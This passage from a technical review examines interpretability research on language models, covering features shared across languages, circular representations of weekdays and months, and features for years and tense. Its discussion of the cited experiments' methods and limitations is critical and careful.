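Without corrections, the largest cross-layer transcoder for a smaller, 18-layer model predicted the same next token as that model on only 50% of test prompts. These were fairly hard prompts, on which the model was right but less than 80% confident. The corrections are defined so that the replacement matches the original exactly on the prompt under study, but Ameisen and colleagues point out that the two could still reach the same output by different mechanisms.

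A bigger problem here is that the method treats attention patterns as fixed. The step from "antonym" and "small" to "large" seems to work mainly by changing those patterns, so the graph can't explain the central step of the computation. Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge this weakness.

So the claim rests mostly on the swaps, which Lindsey and colleagues made in Haiku itself after settling on the labels and groups. Some of the changes in intermediate features follow automatically from how the edits hold activations in place, so the evidence that counts is the change in the output word, which comes from one short sentence. They say that their graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that they present the successes.

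The analysis also covered prompts about the color of eggplants, the capital of Peru and the chemical symbol for gold. In these, a few shared features made up 0.8–2.6% of each graph's nodes but carried 10–58% of its paths. "Lima" and "Au" are the same in English and French, though, so those two prompts give little evidence about how the model chooses between these languages.

A broader test compared whole paragraphs with their translations. For two texts with sets of active features $A$ and $B$, the overlap is

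$$J = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

that is, the features active in both divided by those active in either. The control was the overlap between unrelated paragraphs in the same two languages. Translations shared the most features in the middle layers and few at the beginning and end. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) puts the proportion of shared features in Haiku at more than twice that in a smaller model. The two models have different dictionaries, however, which could account for some of the difference.

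### Grammar across 23 languages

Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, looked for shared representations of grammar rather than vocabulary. They studied 23 languages in two models: Llama 3 8B, whose training text was over 90% English, and Aya 23 8B, which was built for these 23 languages.

For each grammatical property, such as number, gender or tense, they trained a separate linear probe in each language on activations from the middle layer. They then estimated how much each sparse autoencoder feature affected each probe. The basic estimate, called attribution patching, is

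$$\text{effect} \approx \frac{\partial m}{\partial f_i}\,\bigl(f_i^{\text{patch}} - f_i^{\text{clean}}\bigr)$$

where $m$ is the probe's score and the bracket is the change in the feature's strength between two contrasting inputs. If the slope is 0.5 and the strength would fall from 4 to 0, the estimated effect is −2. Because the slope can change along the way, they combined the slopes at ten points between the two values.

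They kept the 32 most influential features for each probe and compared the lists across languages. The overlap $J$ reached 50% for some properties, or about 21 shared features between two lists of 32. One feature was among the most influential in all 15 languages that have grammatical gender. The overlap was about the same in both models, so sharing features across languages doesn't seem to require a balanced training mixture. Features for different grammatical properties overlapped by only 13.9% on average, which suggests that the sharing isn't just due to a few features that affect every probe.

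Removing every feature that was influential in at least two languages lowered the probes' performance in Llama 3 to 61% on average, close to chance. Removing only the most multilingual quarter of these features lowered it to 64%. Brinkmann and colleagues conclude that a few widely shared features account for most of the effect. But their ranking also took account of how strongly each feature affected the probes, so the top quarter was bound to contain many of the strongest features. The probes also aren't part of the model, so the experiment shows that a classifier can detect French plurals through features that also mark German plurals, but not that Llama uses those features when it writes French.

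They tested this in translation, using English, French, German and Turkish, and chose one feature each for tense, gender and number. While the model translated, they set the feature at the last token of each step to a multiple of its highest observed strength, leaving the reconstruction error unchanged. They then fed the finished translation back into the unedited model and checked whether the probe's label had changed, for example from present to past. They tested 64 examples in each setting. Editing one feature was often enough to change the label, though not for every property, and the labels for other properties rarely changed.

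So at least some shared features affect what the model writes in several languages, though perhaps not equally. On more natural sentences, the researchers had to tune the strength separately for each property and language, and some outputs were still incoherent. A plural feature fully independent of language should need about the same strength in French as in German. The researchers also noticed that some features with a large effect on the probes had little effect on the model's writing.

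### One language in two scripts

Translations differ in script, words and grammar at once. Serbian allows a cleaner comparison because people write it in both Latin and Cyrillic letters, which map nearly one-to-one. Writing the same sentence in each script gives the model completely different tokens without changing the words or grammar.

Karne (2026), in *One Language, Two Scripts*, used 30 Serbian sentences, each with a paraphrase and an unrelated sentence, plus English versions of all of them. He compared the features active at the last token in five Gemma 3 models, ranging from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. These are the average overlaps:

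| Pair of sentences | Overlap $J$ |
|---|---|
| Same sentence, different scripts | 0.58 |
| Sentence and paraphrase, same script | 0.54 |
| Sentence and paraphrase, different scripts | 0.47 |
| Unrelated sentences, same script | 0.28 |
| Unrelated sentences, different scripts | 0.28 |
| Unrelated sentences, Serbian and English | 0.19 |

The two same-script rows also include English pairs. If two sentences activate equally many features, an overlap of $J$ means they share a fraction $2J/(1+J)$ of them. An overlap of 0.58 therefore corresponds to about 73% shared features, and the control of 0.28 to about 44%.

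In the lower rows, unrelated Serbian sentences in different scripts overlap as much as those in the same script, and more than Serbian and English sentences do. Some of these features therefore seem to respond to Serbian as a language, regardless of the alphabet. This is better evidence of language features than the 2023 feature for Arabic script.

For the same sentence in two scripts, the overlap rose from 0.50 in the smallest model to 0.65 in the largest, while the overlap between unrelated sentences in different scripts fell from about 0.42 to 0.21. But even in the largest model, changing the script changes many of the active features. Karne didn't intervene on any of the features, so it isn't known whether the model uses the shared ones.

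### Slang in English, Hebrew and Russian

Informal language is a harder case, because slang differs so much between cultures. Kialy, Shtarkberg and Klein (2026), in *A Universal Vibe?*, collected sentences with words that have both a literal and a slang meaning, such as "fire" in "a big fire in London" and "straight fire", so the word alone can't distinguish the two uses. For each feature in Gemma 2 9B, they measured how often it was active on the slang uses, subtracted how often it was active on the literal ones, and kept the 100 features with the largest differences in each of three languages. At layer 20, 10 features were on all three lists, 30 were on two and 210 were on only one. The numbers at layer 9 were nearly the same (9, 32 and 209). When they shuffled the slang and literal labels 10,000 times as a control, the three lists shared 0.74 features on average and never more than 7.

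Most of the signal is therefore specific to one language, with a small shared core. Some of the language-specific part may be specific to individual words, since the Hebrew data cover only 18 words and the Russian data 15. The shared core might also represent praise rather than informality, because many of the example words express praise when used as slang, including the Hebrew for "fire" and the Russian for "gun", and shuffling the labels can't separate the two. Kialy and colleagues have better evidence from steering. Steering with the shared features changed how formal the output was in all three languages and in six others not used to find them, including Japanese, Thai and Georgian.

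### Dictionaries trained to ignore language

A researcher can also train a sparse autoencoder to learn more features that are shared across languages. Bogdanov and Huang (2026), in *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders*, had five small models solve school math problems in six languages and kept the problems that a model solved correctly in all six. They trained one autoencoder in the usual way and another with an extra loss that rewards similar features for the same problem in different languages.

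In the ordinary dictionaries, the share of active features common to two languages depended mostly on the model. It was 87–96% in Gemma 3 4B and 4–6% in Llama 3.2 3B. In two Qwen models, it rose with depth from 11–15% to 50–62%.

These percentages are hard to take at face value. They compare tokens at the same distance from the end of two solutions, and those tokens needn't mean the same thing. If such tokens share 90% of their features, many of the features are probably active on almost every token. The Llama dictionaries were trained on only 60 problems, whereas Brinkmann and colleagues used 250 million tokens of text, so the low figure for Llama may come from poor training.

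To test whether the shared features are interchangeable, Bogdanov and Huang replaced the features' strengths in one language with those from another and measured how much the model's next-token probabilities changed per feature. A smaller change means the values are easier to exchange. Values from the same problem in another language changed the probabilities less than values from a different problem in 86% of comparisons, and less than random values in 93%.

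The extra loss made the features look more alike across languages at nearly every layer of every model. It made them more interchangeable at all 25 layers tested in the Qwen models, but at only 7 of 17 in Llama and none of 16 in Gemma. So overlap scores alone, including those for Serbian, can't show that a model uses a feature the same way in two languages.

### English as the default

In Haiku, the shared features often lean towards English. The multilingual features for largeness often directly raise the scores of the English words "large" and "big", while other languages depend more on additional features for producing words in that language. Suppose the shared features add 3 to the score of "large" and 1 to that of "grand", and French features add 4 to "grand". On French text, "grand" scores 5 and "large" scores 3. Without the French features, "grand" scores only 1, so "large" has the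 higher score even though no English feature is active.

This arrangement would explain why random pushes moved some of Srivastav's Qwen models from Chinese towards English, because the pushes may mainly weaken what keeps the model in Chinese. It also fits Wong and colleagues' explanation for the lack of clear English features.

But English also has features of its own, so it isn't simply the default when every other language is absent. Haiku has features for English quotation marks, which work mostly by suppressing other features that would suppress the English word. The main one they suppress promotes "large" in Romance languages such as French and demotes it in other languages, especially English. Deng and colleagues' French and Spanish features overlap in a similar way in some layers of Gemma. A model with features like these doesn't have a separate switch for each language. The sharing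 doesn't always follow language families, either. In the slang experiment, Hebrew shared 14 features with Russian alone at layer 20 and only 5 with English alone. Kialy and colleagues think this may be because the model saw less text in Hebrew and Russian.

A model can default to English at the output without representing meaning in English in its middle layers, but researchers disagree about whether models do this. Lindsey and colleagues cite one group that found that models favor English representations and another that found shared representations closest to English. The sharing doesn't seem to depend on English. In *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025) trained models on different mixtures of languages and found highly similar features across languages, with language-specific processing appearing in later layers.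 Models trained without any English had the same kind of shared structure.

The evidence supports the view that researchers can change a model's language signal separately from meaning, and that the languages share a space biased towards English. The signal is spread over groups of features, and the only experiment that swaps it while keeping a traced computation intact used one sentence and very strong edits. In that experiment, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the French features and added English ones at the same time. Suppressing the French features alone would test whether the model treats French and English as equal alternatives. If it still answered "large", the French features would be overriding an English default.

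## Are days, months and years single features or points on a shape?

Languages have no natural order, so a separate direction for each one is a reasonable guess. Time is harder to represent this way because years have an order, and weekdays and months have an order that repeats. A single direction could represent years, with later years further along it. But if weekdays ran along a single direction from Monday at 0 to Sunday at 6, Sunday would be as far as possible from the Monday after it. Seven directions at right angles don't work well either, because every day would be equally far from every other. Placing the days in order around a circle keeps neighboring days together, and this requires two dimensions.

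In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024), Engels, Michaud and colleagues found circles like this in language models. They argue that some of a model's basic units have several dimensions. If so, no single dictionary feature could be one of those units.

### What makes two dimensions one thing

In their version of the superposition hypothesis, an activation is still a sum of many sparse parts, but each part can have several dimensions:

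$$\mathbf{x} = \sum_j V_j\,\mathbf{f}_j$$

where $\mathbf{f}_j$ is a short list of numbers and the columns of $V_j$ are the directions it uses. This needs a rule for what counts as one part, because anyone can put two unrelated numbers in a list. Engels and colleagues call a part reducible if some rotation and shift splits it into pieces $\mathbf{a}$ and $\mathbf{b}$ in one of two ways. The pieces may be statistically independent, as latitude and longitude roughly are. Or the data may be a mixture, in which some of the points lie in fewer dimensions than the whole. Seven weekday directions with only one active at a time would be a mixture. A part that splits in neither way is irreducible.

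Real data rarely meets either condition exactly, so they measure how close it comes:

$$S(\mathbf{f}) = \min I(\mathbf{a};\mathbf{b}), \qquad M_\epsilon(\mathbf{f}) = \max_{\mathbf{v},c}\, P\bigl(|z| < \epsilon\, z_{\text{rms}}\bigr)$$

$S$ is the smallest mutual information between the pieces (how much one reveals about the other) over all rotations. In two dimensions, $z = \mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{f} + c$ measures how far a point lies from a straight line, and $z_{\text{rms}}$ is its typical size (the root mean square over all points). $M_\epsilon$ is the largest share of points that fit in a narrow band around any one line. A smooth circle has a high $S$, because knowing one coordinate narrows the other to two values, and a low $M_\epsilon$, because no narrow band around a line contains a large share of its points.

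### Circles in the dictionary

Each feature in a sparse autoencoder is one-dimensional, so the autoencoder has to represent a circle with a group of features. In a toy experiment with points on a circle, an autoencoder with two features used both for every point, which the sparsity penalty discourages. One with ten features spread them around the circle and used only some of them for each point. Neighboring features then point in similar directions, so grouping a dictionary's features by direction should recover the circle.

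Engels and colleagues sorted about 25,000 features from layer 7 of GPT-2 into 1,000 clusters and looked at roughly half of the clusters. They also clustered 65,536 features from layer 8 of Mistral 7B by linking each feature to its two nearest neighbors and dropping links with a cosine similarity below 0.5. For each cluster, they rebuilt the activations from its features alone and plotted them along the directions of greatest variation.

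In GPT-2, separate clusters showed the weekdays, the months and the years of the twentieth century in order around a circle. Mistral had circles for days and months, with "weekend" between Saturday and Sunday and "winter" between December and January. Chance can't explain the order of the months, since only one of about 20 million circular arrangements ($11!/2$) is correct. But the circle might form because neighboring months occur in similar contexts in text, whether or not the model uses it to calculate.

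The three GPT-2 clusters ranked 9th (days), 28th (months) and 15th (years) out of 1,000 on a score combining $S$ and $M_\epsilon$. Many of the other high-ranking clusters had no obvious meaning, and Engels and colleagues don't know why they found so few clear examples.

### Two days after Saturday

Number the days from Monday as 0 to Sunday as 6, and put day $k$ at an angle of $2\pi k/7$. Saturday is then at $(-0.22, -0.97)$. Moving two days ahead is a rotation by two sevenths of a turn, $\theta = 4\pi/7$:

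$$\begin{pmatrix}\cos\theta & -\sin\theta\\ \sin\theta & \cos\theta\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}-0.22\\ -0.97\end{pmatrix} \approx \begin{pmatrix}1\\ 0\end{pmatrix}$$

which is Monday. The same rotation takes Monday to Wednesday and Thursday to Saturday.

Seven separate weekday features could describe the same activations just as accurately, but "two days later" would then need seven unrelated rules, one for each starting day, and durations from one to seven days would need 49. The seven features would also have no order, so nothing about them would look wrong if someone swapped the labels "Saturday" and "Wednesday".

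Engels and colleagues tested whether models use the circles with questions such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is". These are the numbers of correct answers:

| | Weekdays (49 questions) | Months (144 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |
| Guessing | 7 | 12 |

GPT-2 has the circles but can't do the task, so a circle alone doesn't show that a model calculates with it. On the Saturday question, Mistral correctly answers Monday, while Llama answers Tuesday. Their errors also differ overall. Of Mistral's 18 wrong weekdays, 13 are one day early, as one would expect from a slightly inaccurate calculation on ordered days. Of Llama's 20 wrong answers, 18 are Tuesday or Thursday, which doesn't look like a small error in position on a circle.

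For the interventions, they fitted a linear map $P$ from the five main directions of variation at the weekday token, the rows of $W$, to the day's position on a circle. They then put in the position of a different day $\alpha'$ and set everything else at that token to its average $\bar{\mathbf{x}}$ over all prompts:

$$\mathbf{x}^{*} = \bar{\mathbf{x}} + W^{\top}P^{+}\bigl(\text{circle}(\alpha') - PW\bar{\mathbf{x}}\bigr)$$

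where $P^{+}$ maps a position on the circle back to the five directions. In the early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as copying the whole activation from a prompt with the other day. It usually did better than copying only the five main directions. That comparison favors the circle, though, because copying five directions leaves any other trace of the old day in place, while the circle edit averages it away.

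They also tried positions all over the plane, including far inside and outside the circle, and Mistral's answer depended mainly on the angle. This shows that the plane encodes the day of the week, but a model that stored seven directions in the plane and picked the nearest one would behave the same way.

The plane from the clustered features also worked. At layer 8, it left the original answer's score 2.01 below the new answer's, compared with 2.58 below for a circle fitted directly to the task. When both were reused at layer 6 without refitting, the plane still gave a gap of 2.32, while the fitted circle had no effect. The clustered features therefore seem to capture something more general than the circle fitted to one task.

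### Adding in tens

However, the model may not do the calculation on the weekday circle. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) trained probes on ordinary addition and applied them to questions about weekdays, months and hours. At layer 18 of a Llama model, the sums in all three tasks lay on circles with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, instead of 7, 12 or 24. If Monday is 0, 1 and 8 both mean Tuesday and are the same point on a circle with period 7, but they are 0.1 and 0.8 of the way around a circle with period 10.

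Setting the sum to a new value along these directions also steered the answers. For "two days after Saturday", the model therefore seems to compute something like $5 + 2 = 7$ and then convert 7 into Monday. Rotating by two sevenths of a circle would also give the right answer, but this model probably doesn't do that.

This is compatible with the interventions by Engels and colleagues, which changed the starting day before the model did the sum. They also found a circle for the answer in a late layer of Mistral, after subtracting what could be predicted from the starting day alone and from the duration alone. They took the circle as a hint that the model uses trigonometry, but a model that added in tens and then looked up the day could also have a circle for the answer.

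### Is there anything between Monday and Tuesday?

If the circle represents time continuously, the points between two days should also be meaningful. Engels and colleagues found some evidence of this in Mistral, where "very early on Tuesday" moved the activation slightly towards Monday and "very late" moved it towards Wednesday.

In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) steered Llama 3.1 8B around the circle of days, along a curve drawn through the average layer-28 activations for each day. Moving along the curve from Monday to Thursday shifted the probability smoothly through Tuesday and Wednesday, while moving in a straight line made it jump between days that aren't neighbors. If the days were evenly spaced on a circle, the midpoint of that line would be only 22% of the radius from the center,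 far from any day. The curve passes through the averages for Tuesday and Wednesday by construction, so the order of the answers isn't surprising, and the smooth change between them is the more interesting result.

The answer seems to depend on the layer. When Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, steered the same model at layer 2, its output changed in steps, barely moving near each day and changing quickly between days. At layer 28, close to the output, a mixture of two days turns almost directly into a mixture of two probabilities.

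They also looked for something that might belong in the gaps:

- **Time of day.** Clock times moved activations by at most 6.3° around the circle, compared with 44–60° between neighboring days, and "very rainy" moved them about as much. Steering halfway to the next day changed the hour that the model predicted for a train by about a minute at most. An equally large push outside the weekday plane, along the difference between late and early, changed it by one to two hours.
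- **Uncertainty.** Sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves" moved activations towards the center of the circle, not from one day towards the other.
- **Ordinary text.** In excerpts from the web, the earlier words shifted all seven days together. With that shared shift removed, the activations formed seven clusters.

The weekdays look more like seven separate states in a circular order than a continuous ring, which weakens the case for irreducibility. Under a strict reading of the definition, seven exact points count as a mixture, because a straight line through two of them contains two sevenths of the data. Weekdays are also discrete in real life, so the result may not apply to continuous quantities such as temperature or duration.

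### Dates, durations and years

Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2025), in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, compared several shapes on the same activations. Their method starts from a guess about how far apart two labels should be, $d(y_i, y_j)$, and looks for a linear projection $W$ that reproduces those distances:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{i<j}\left(\lVert W(\mathbf{x}_i - \mathbf{x}_j)\rVert^2 - d(y_i,y_j)^2\right)^2$$

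Suppose the dates of a year run from 0 to 1, and let $\delta = |y_i - y_j|$ for dates $y_i$ and $y_j$. The distance between them is $\delta$ on a line and $2\sin(\pi\min(\delta, 1-\delta))$ on a circle. New Year's Day and New Year's Eve are 1 apart on the line and 0 apart on the circle. We can test which shape is the better guess by comparing how well each fits new examples.

Dates fitted a circle best, and durations fitted a line with logarithmic spacing, although the durations in the test were also spaced that way. The shape also depended on the question. When a prompt asked which person was born in spring, the activations at its last token formed clusters instead of a circle. Different shapes often had very similar scores, and separating them required repeated resampling.

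In Llama 3.2 3B, adding noise to as few as two dimensions of the subspace found this way made the model worse at answering questions about dates. Adding noise to random subspaces of fewer than 100 dimensions had no detectable effect. The model evidently depends on those dimensions, but this doesn't show how the dates are arranged in them, because noise would do similar damage to another arrangement that the model could use.

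The evidence on years is less clear. In an early study, *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models*, O'Neill and Bui (2024) trained an autoencoder with 100 features on GPT-2's attention outputs for sentences such as "The war lasted from 1807 to 18". The features separated the centuries almost perfectly, but the last two digits, which are needed to finish the sentence, appeared only as a noisy gradient.

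Engels and colleagues described the twentieth-century years in GPT-2 as a circle. *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2025) used the same procedure and described them as a curved line. A line makes more sense, since 1900 doesn't follow 1999, and a line that bends far enough can look like a circle. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) used the names of songs, books and movies and found a curve for their release dates, from 1950 to 2020, in Llama 2 7B. This curve can't come just from the digits of a year in the prompt, because the model has to recall the date.

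*What Really Controls Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) tests how well a linear regression can read the years 1990–2024 from activations in five languages. A good fit wouldn't rule out a curve, because if years lay along $(t, t^2)$, the first coordinate would still give the year exactly. *Time in the Residual Stream* (2026) draws a curve through the average activations for ten time horizons, from one day to 500 years, and divides its length by the distance between its ends. This ratio is 1 for a straight line and about 1.57 for a half circle. But one can draw a curve through any ten points in any order, so the curve isn't evidence that the model represents time along it.

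### What autoencoders do with a shape

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, tested directly whether autoencoders recover such shapes (manifolds) or cut them up. They distinguish three outcomes:

| Outcome | How the dictionary represents the shape |
|---|---|
| Capture | A small fixed group of features, no more than the shape has dimensions, rebuilds all of it |
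| Shattering | Different features cover different regions, with little overlap |
| Dilution | Many overlapping features cover it, and no small group is enough |

Bhalla and colleagues trained five kinds of autoencoder on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B and kept those that explained more than 85% of the variance. For each shape, they added features one at a time, always choosing the one that explained the most remaining variance. The improvement leveled off only well after the number of features had passed the number of dimensions. They classify this as dilution.

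For weekdays, features specialized in particular days. For years, some features followed the last digit and others followed the decade, so 1987 might activate one feature for years ending in 7 and another for the 1980s. Last digit and decade are nearly independent, so by Engels and colleagues' definition, a year might split into smaller units.

A shape could also use up a large part of an autoencoder's dictionary. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, found that toy autoencoders kept lowering their loss by covering a circle with dozens of features. In one simulation, a single common shape took up so many features that an autoencoder with 100 million of them found only 3 million of the properties in the data. But when the points also varied in their distance from the center, the loss leveled off early. This may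 be true of the weekday circles, since Engels and colleagues found that their radius varies with a kind of intensity. It is not yet known whether real autoencoders waste features on shapes.

### Can the group be the unit?

Bhalla and colleagues argue that these results are evidence against reading features one at a time, but not against autoencoders in general. A dictionary that reconstructs activations accurately has to preserve their shape, even if it spreads that shape over many features. Researchers could then find the features that together represent the shape and treat them as one unit.

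Finding the group is harder than it looked in 2024. On a flat, regular circle, the directions for Monday and Tuesday have a cosine similarity of 0.62, but those for Monday and Thursday have $-0.90$. Engels and colleagues could still connect them through the days in between, but a missing link can break the chain. In a test with three features each for days, colors and temperature, similarity of direction failed to separate the groups. Bhalla and colleagues got better results from which features are active together, using the Ising model from physics:

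$$p(\mathbf{s}) \propto \exp\Bigl(\sum_{i<j} J_{ij}s_is_j + \sum_i h_is_i\Bigr)$$

Here $s_i$ is 1 if feature $i$ is active and $-1$ if not, and $h_i$ accounts for how often it is active overall. The coupling $J_{ij}$ is positive for features that tend to be active together and negative for features that exclude each other. Weekday features that are never active on the same token would have strongly negative couplings, which can identify them as a group. The method is described as a workaround, because features that respond to several things blur the couplings.

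Even with the right group of features, swapping one day for another can't show that the group is a better unit than its members, because subtracting a Saturday feature and adding a Wednesday feature may move the activation to the same place as a rotation would. The interventions on the weekday plane also used whole activations for comparison, not edits to single features.

A better test would use an operation that applies to every member. A linear map in a plane has four unknown numbers, so two examples, such as Monday to Tuesday and Tuesday to Wednesday, determine it. Suppose the same map also moved the other five days one day ahead, and the model's answers changed to match. We would expect that result if the days were points on a shape in the plane, but not if they were seven separate features. It would also support the shape if dictionaries from different training runs had different weekday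 features that spanned the same plane.

Neither result would show that the model itself uses a rotation. To show that, an intervention has to change a quantity the model computes, as *Arithmetic in the Wild* does with the sum. The paper found its directions using ordinary addition, yet they also steered answers about days, months and hours, which a feature for Saturday couldn't do. This is the best evidence so far for a unit with several dimensions, but it supports circles for numbers more than the circle of weekdays.

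## Do time features control what a model says about time?

Researchers tested the circles for weekdays and months on calendar arithmetic, which is only about dates. More often, a date affects the answer to a question about something else, such as who won an award in 2020, or whether "was" or "will" comes next. Changing time features can alter these answers too, but disrupting the features has worked better than using them to add a chosen year. A model's answers about time also don't all seem to depend on the same internal quantity.

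### General, year-specific and event features

*Identifying Temporal Features within Transcoders for Time Sensitive Factual Recall* (Govindan, Pagnucco and Song, 2026) uses questions about facts that change, such as who won the MTV Europe Music Award for Best Video. Each question has one version with a year, one with the word "recently" and one with no reference to time. The experiments mainly use Gemma 2 2B, with a transcoder at each layer.

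They took up to 20 questions each from sport, politics and culture, for the years 2020 to 2024, and drew a graph of how features influence one another for each. If the matrix $A$ holds the direct influences, then $A^2$ holds those that pass through one other feature, and so on. Adding them up gives the total influence $B$, and weighting it by the probability $p_j$ of each output token $j$ gives a score for feature $i$:

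$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = (I - A)^{-1} - I, \qquad S_i = \sum_j p_j B_{ij}$$

Govindan and colleagues kept high-scoring features at the tokens of the year and sorted them by which graphs they appeared in. Gemma has 31 general features, which appear in every graph. They are mostly in layers 4 to 7 and have labels such as "numbers representing years". Each year also has about 40 year-specific features, which appear in every graph for that year. Some of these have labels about events or people instead of numbers, and Govindan and colleagues treat them as a third kind. One in layer 7 is for the coronavirus pandemic, and one in layer 14 is for stock markets and economic indicators.

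These names are slightly stronger than the selection rules justify. A feature that appeared in every graph for 2020 and every graph for 2021 would meet the rule for both years. "General" also means general across only five years, and changing these features had less effect on questions about years further away.

To check the event features, Govindan and colleagues had another language model list people, places and events typical of each year from 2015 to 2024. Gemma's event features were most active on the lists for one or two years and inactive on text with no particular period. But the comparison rescales each feature's activity so that its lowest year is 0 and its highest is 1, which makes a feature that is slightly more active on the 2020 list look as selective as one that is much more active on it.

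Similar features in Qwen3 4B were most active on text with no time period. Govindan and colleagues suggest that Qwen starts with every period and subtracts the irrelevant ones, while Gemma adds the relevant one.

### Taking the year away

To test the general features, the researchers changed each strength $f$ to

$$f' = m(a + f)$$

at every token except the last two. For Gemma, they used $a = 1$ and $m = -2$. They call this ablation, but it reverses the features instead of removing them. A feature of strength 10 goes to −22, where removal would take it to 0, and even an inactive feature goes to −2.

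They then measured how well the model's answers matched the correct ones for the named year, using F1, a measure of word overlap that runs from 0 to 1. These are the scores for 2020 in three models, with the other two using slightly different values of $a$ and $m$:

| | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen3 4B | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question names the year | 0.908 | 0.896 | 0.988 |
| Same, general time features reversed | 0.381 | 0.404 | 0.496 |
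| Same, random features reversed | 0.736 | 0.475 | 0.003 |
| Question says "recently" | 0.514 | 0.557 | 0.584 |

On Gemma, changing the time features lowers the score much more than changing the random ones. On Qwen, the two sets lower it by similar amounts, and on Llama, the random features lower it far more than the time features do, so a lower score alone doesn't show that a feature has anything to do with time.

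A more specific measure is the probability of the answer to the "recently" version minus the probability of the answer for the named year. On Gemma, reversing the time features raised this difference from −0.052 to 0.035, so the "recently" answer became the more likely one. Reversing random features raised it only to −0.048. On Qwen, the difference rose from −0.120 to −0.015 with the time features reversed and to −0.036 with random ones reversed, a much less convincing contrast between the two.

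Even the Gemma control may be too easy to beat if most of the random features were inactive. Reversing an inactive feature changes its strength by only 2, while reversing a feature of strength 10 changes it by 32.

Reversing the general features must have damaged something besides Gemma's sense of the year. If the edit had only erased the year, Gemma should have scored about as well as it does on the "recently" questions, but it scored 0.381 against 0.514, and many of its answers matched neither version. Editing only the five most influential general features had fewer side effects. It brought the difference between the two answers to about zero while keeping the score at 0.562.

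The side effects on tasks unrelated to time also vary by model. Gemma's score on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, rose from 0.262 to 0.307 when the general features were reversed, but Qwen's fell from 0.515 to 0.310. Features for four-digit numbers could plausibly matter for both years and arithmetic, though the large effect of random features on Qwen suggests that the edit may have been too strong.

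### Putting a year in

To test steering, Govindan and colleagues asked Gemma the "recently" questions while amplifying the features for a chosen year, with $a = 1$ and $m = 5$. The scores below measure how closely Gemma's answers match the answer for that year. All the scores are low, even when the question names the year, so these questions were evidently harder than those used for ablation.

| | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
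|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Recently" | 0.071 | 0.085 | 0.020 | 0.046 | 0.081 |
| "Recently", year features amplified | 0.177 | 0.157 | 0.151 | 0.209 | 0.093 |
| Question names the year | 0.351 | 0.370 | 0.416 | 0.320 | 0.148 |
| Share of the gap closed | 38% | 25% | 33% | 59% | 18% |

The features usually close less than half the gap that a few words in the prompt would close. The paper is inconsistent about the size of the effect. Its text describes shifts in probability of 0.002 to 0.011, but in its main table of steering results, the difference between the two answers shifts by 0 to 0.136. An appendix gives a score of 0.231 for 2020 instead of 0.177, perhaps because that run edited more layers. The paper has no steering control with random features, so it isn't clear how much of the gain depends on choosing the right ones.

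Govindan and colleagues suggest several reasons why steering was weak. The edit adds the year at nearly every token, but the word "recently" stays in the prompt and may counteract it. The edit also does not change attention, so if the model normally gets the year from a token that looks like a date, adding year features to the word "award" may have little effect.

Steering towards a year is also unreliable without a transcoder. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* steers a model's answers about when songs, films and books came out by adding points from its curve of release years. It counts steering as successful when the model's answer is within two years of the target, and the success rate depends heavily on the target year and the layer.

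### Tense features that help with the wrong tense

Tense might be easier to control because it has only three values here: past, present and future. In *TenseLoC*, Tumurchuluun, Al Ghussin and colleagues (2025) studied tense in Llama 3.1 8B across eight languages. They added noise to the tokens that carry the tense, then restored the original activations in a few layers at a time. Restoring the attention output around layer 16 did the most to recover the correct tense.

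For this, the researchers trained their own autoencoders on Wikipedia text in seven languages, because the public Llama Scope autoencoders reconstruct the activations too poorly. Passing the activations through Llama Scope at layers 15 and 16, without changing any feature, cut accuracy on past-tense questions from 0.81 to 0.13, below the 0.33 expected from guessing.

The questions were multiple choice. For example, "Yesterday, the dog ___ at the mailman" comes with the options "barks", "barked" and "will bark", and the model has to answer with a letter. To find features for each tense, Tumurchuluun and colleagues looked for ones that pointed towards words like "did" and "will" and also helped a classifier tell the tenses apart. They kept those that improved accuracy on 30 practice questions, then tested them on 500 new questions per tense. This is the accuracy in English with the features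 at both layers multiplied by 5:

| Features amplified | Past questions | Present questions | Future questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.81 | 0.39 | 0.77 |
| Past | 0.80 | 0.36 | 0.84 |
| Present | 0.72 | 0.50 | 0.81 |
| Future | 0.76 | 0.48 | 0.82 |

The rise from 0.39 to 0.50 is the study's main result, and the present features behave somewhat like a control for tense, since they also make the model worse at past questions. The past features don't behave like one. A feature that pushes the model towards the past should make it choose "barked" more often even when the sentence begins with "Tomorrow", so accuracy on future questions should fall. Instead it rose by 7 points, while accuracy on past questions fell slightly. Past features worked better at layer 15 alone, but they still improved accuracy more on future questions (from 0.77 to 0.85) than on past questions (from 0.81 to 0.84).

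The overlap between the selected features makes this less surprising. All 6 past features and all 11 present features are also among the 24 future features, so amplifying the "future" features also amplifies all the "past" ones. Many of these features may help the model to tell verb forms apart, or to do the exercise at all, without favoring any one tense. Amplifying other active features by the same amount would help to test this, but the study has no such control.

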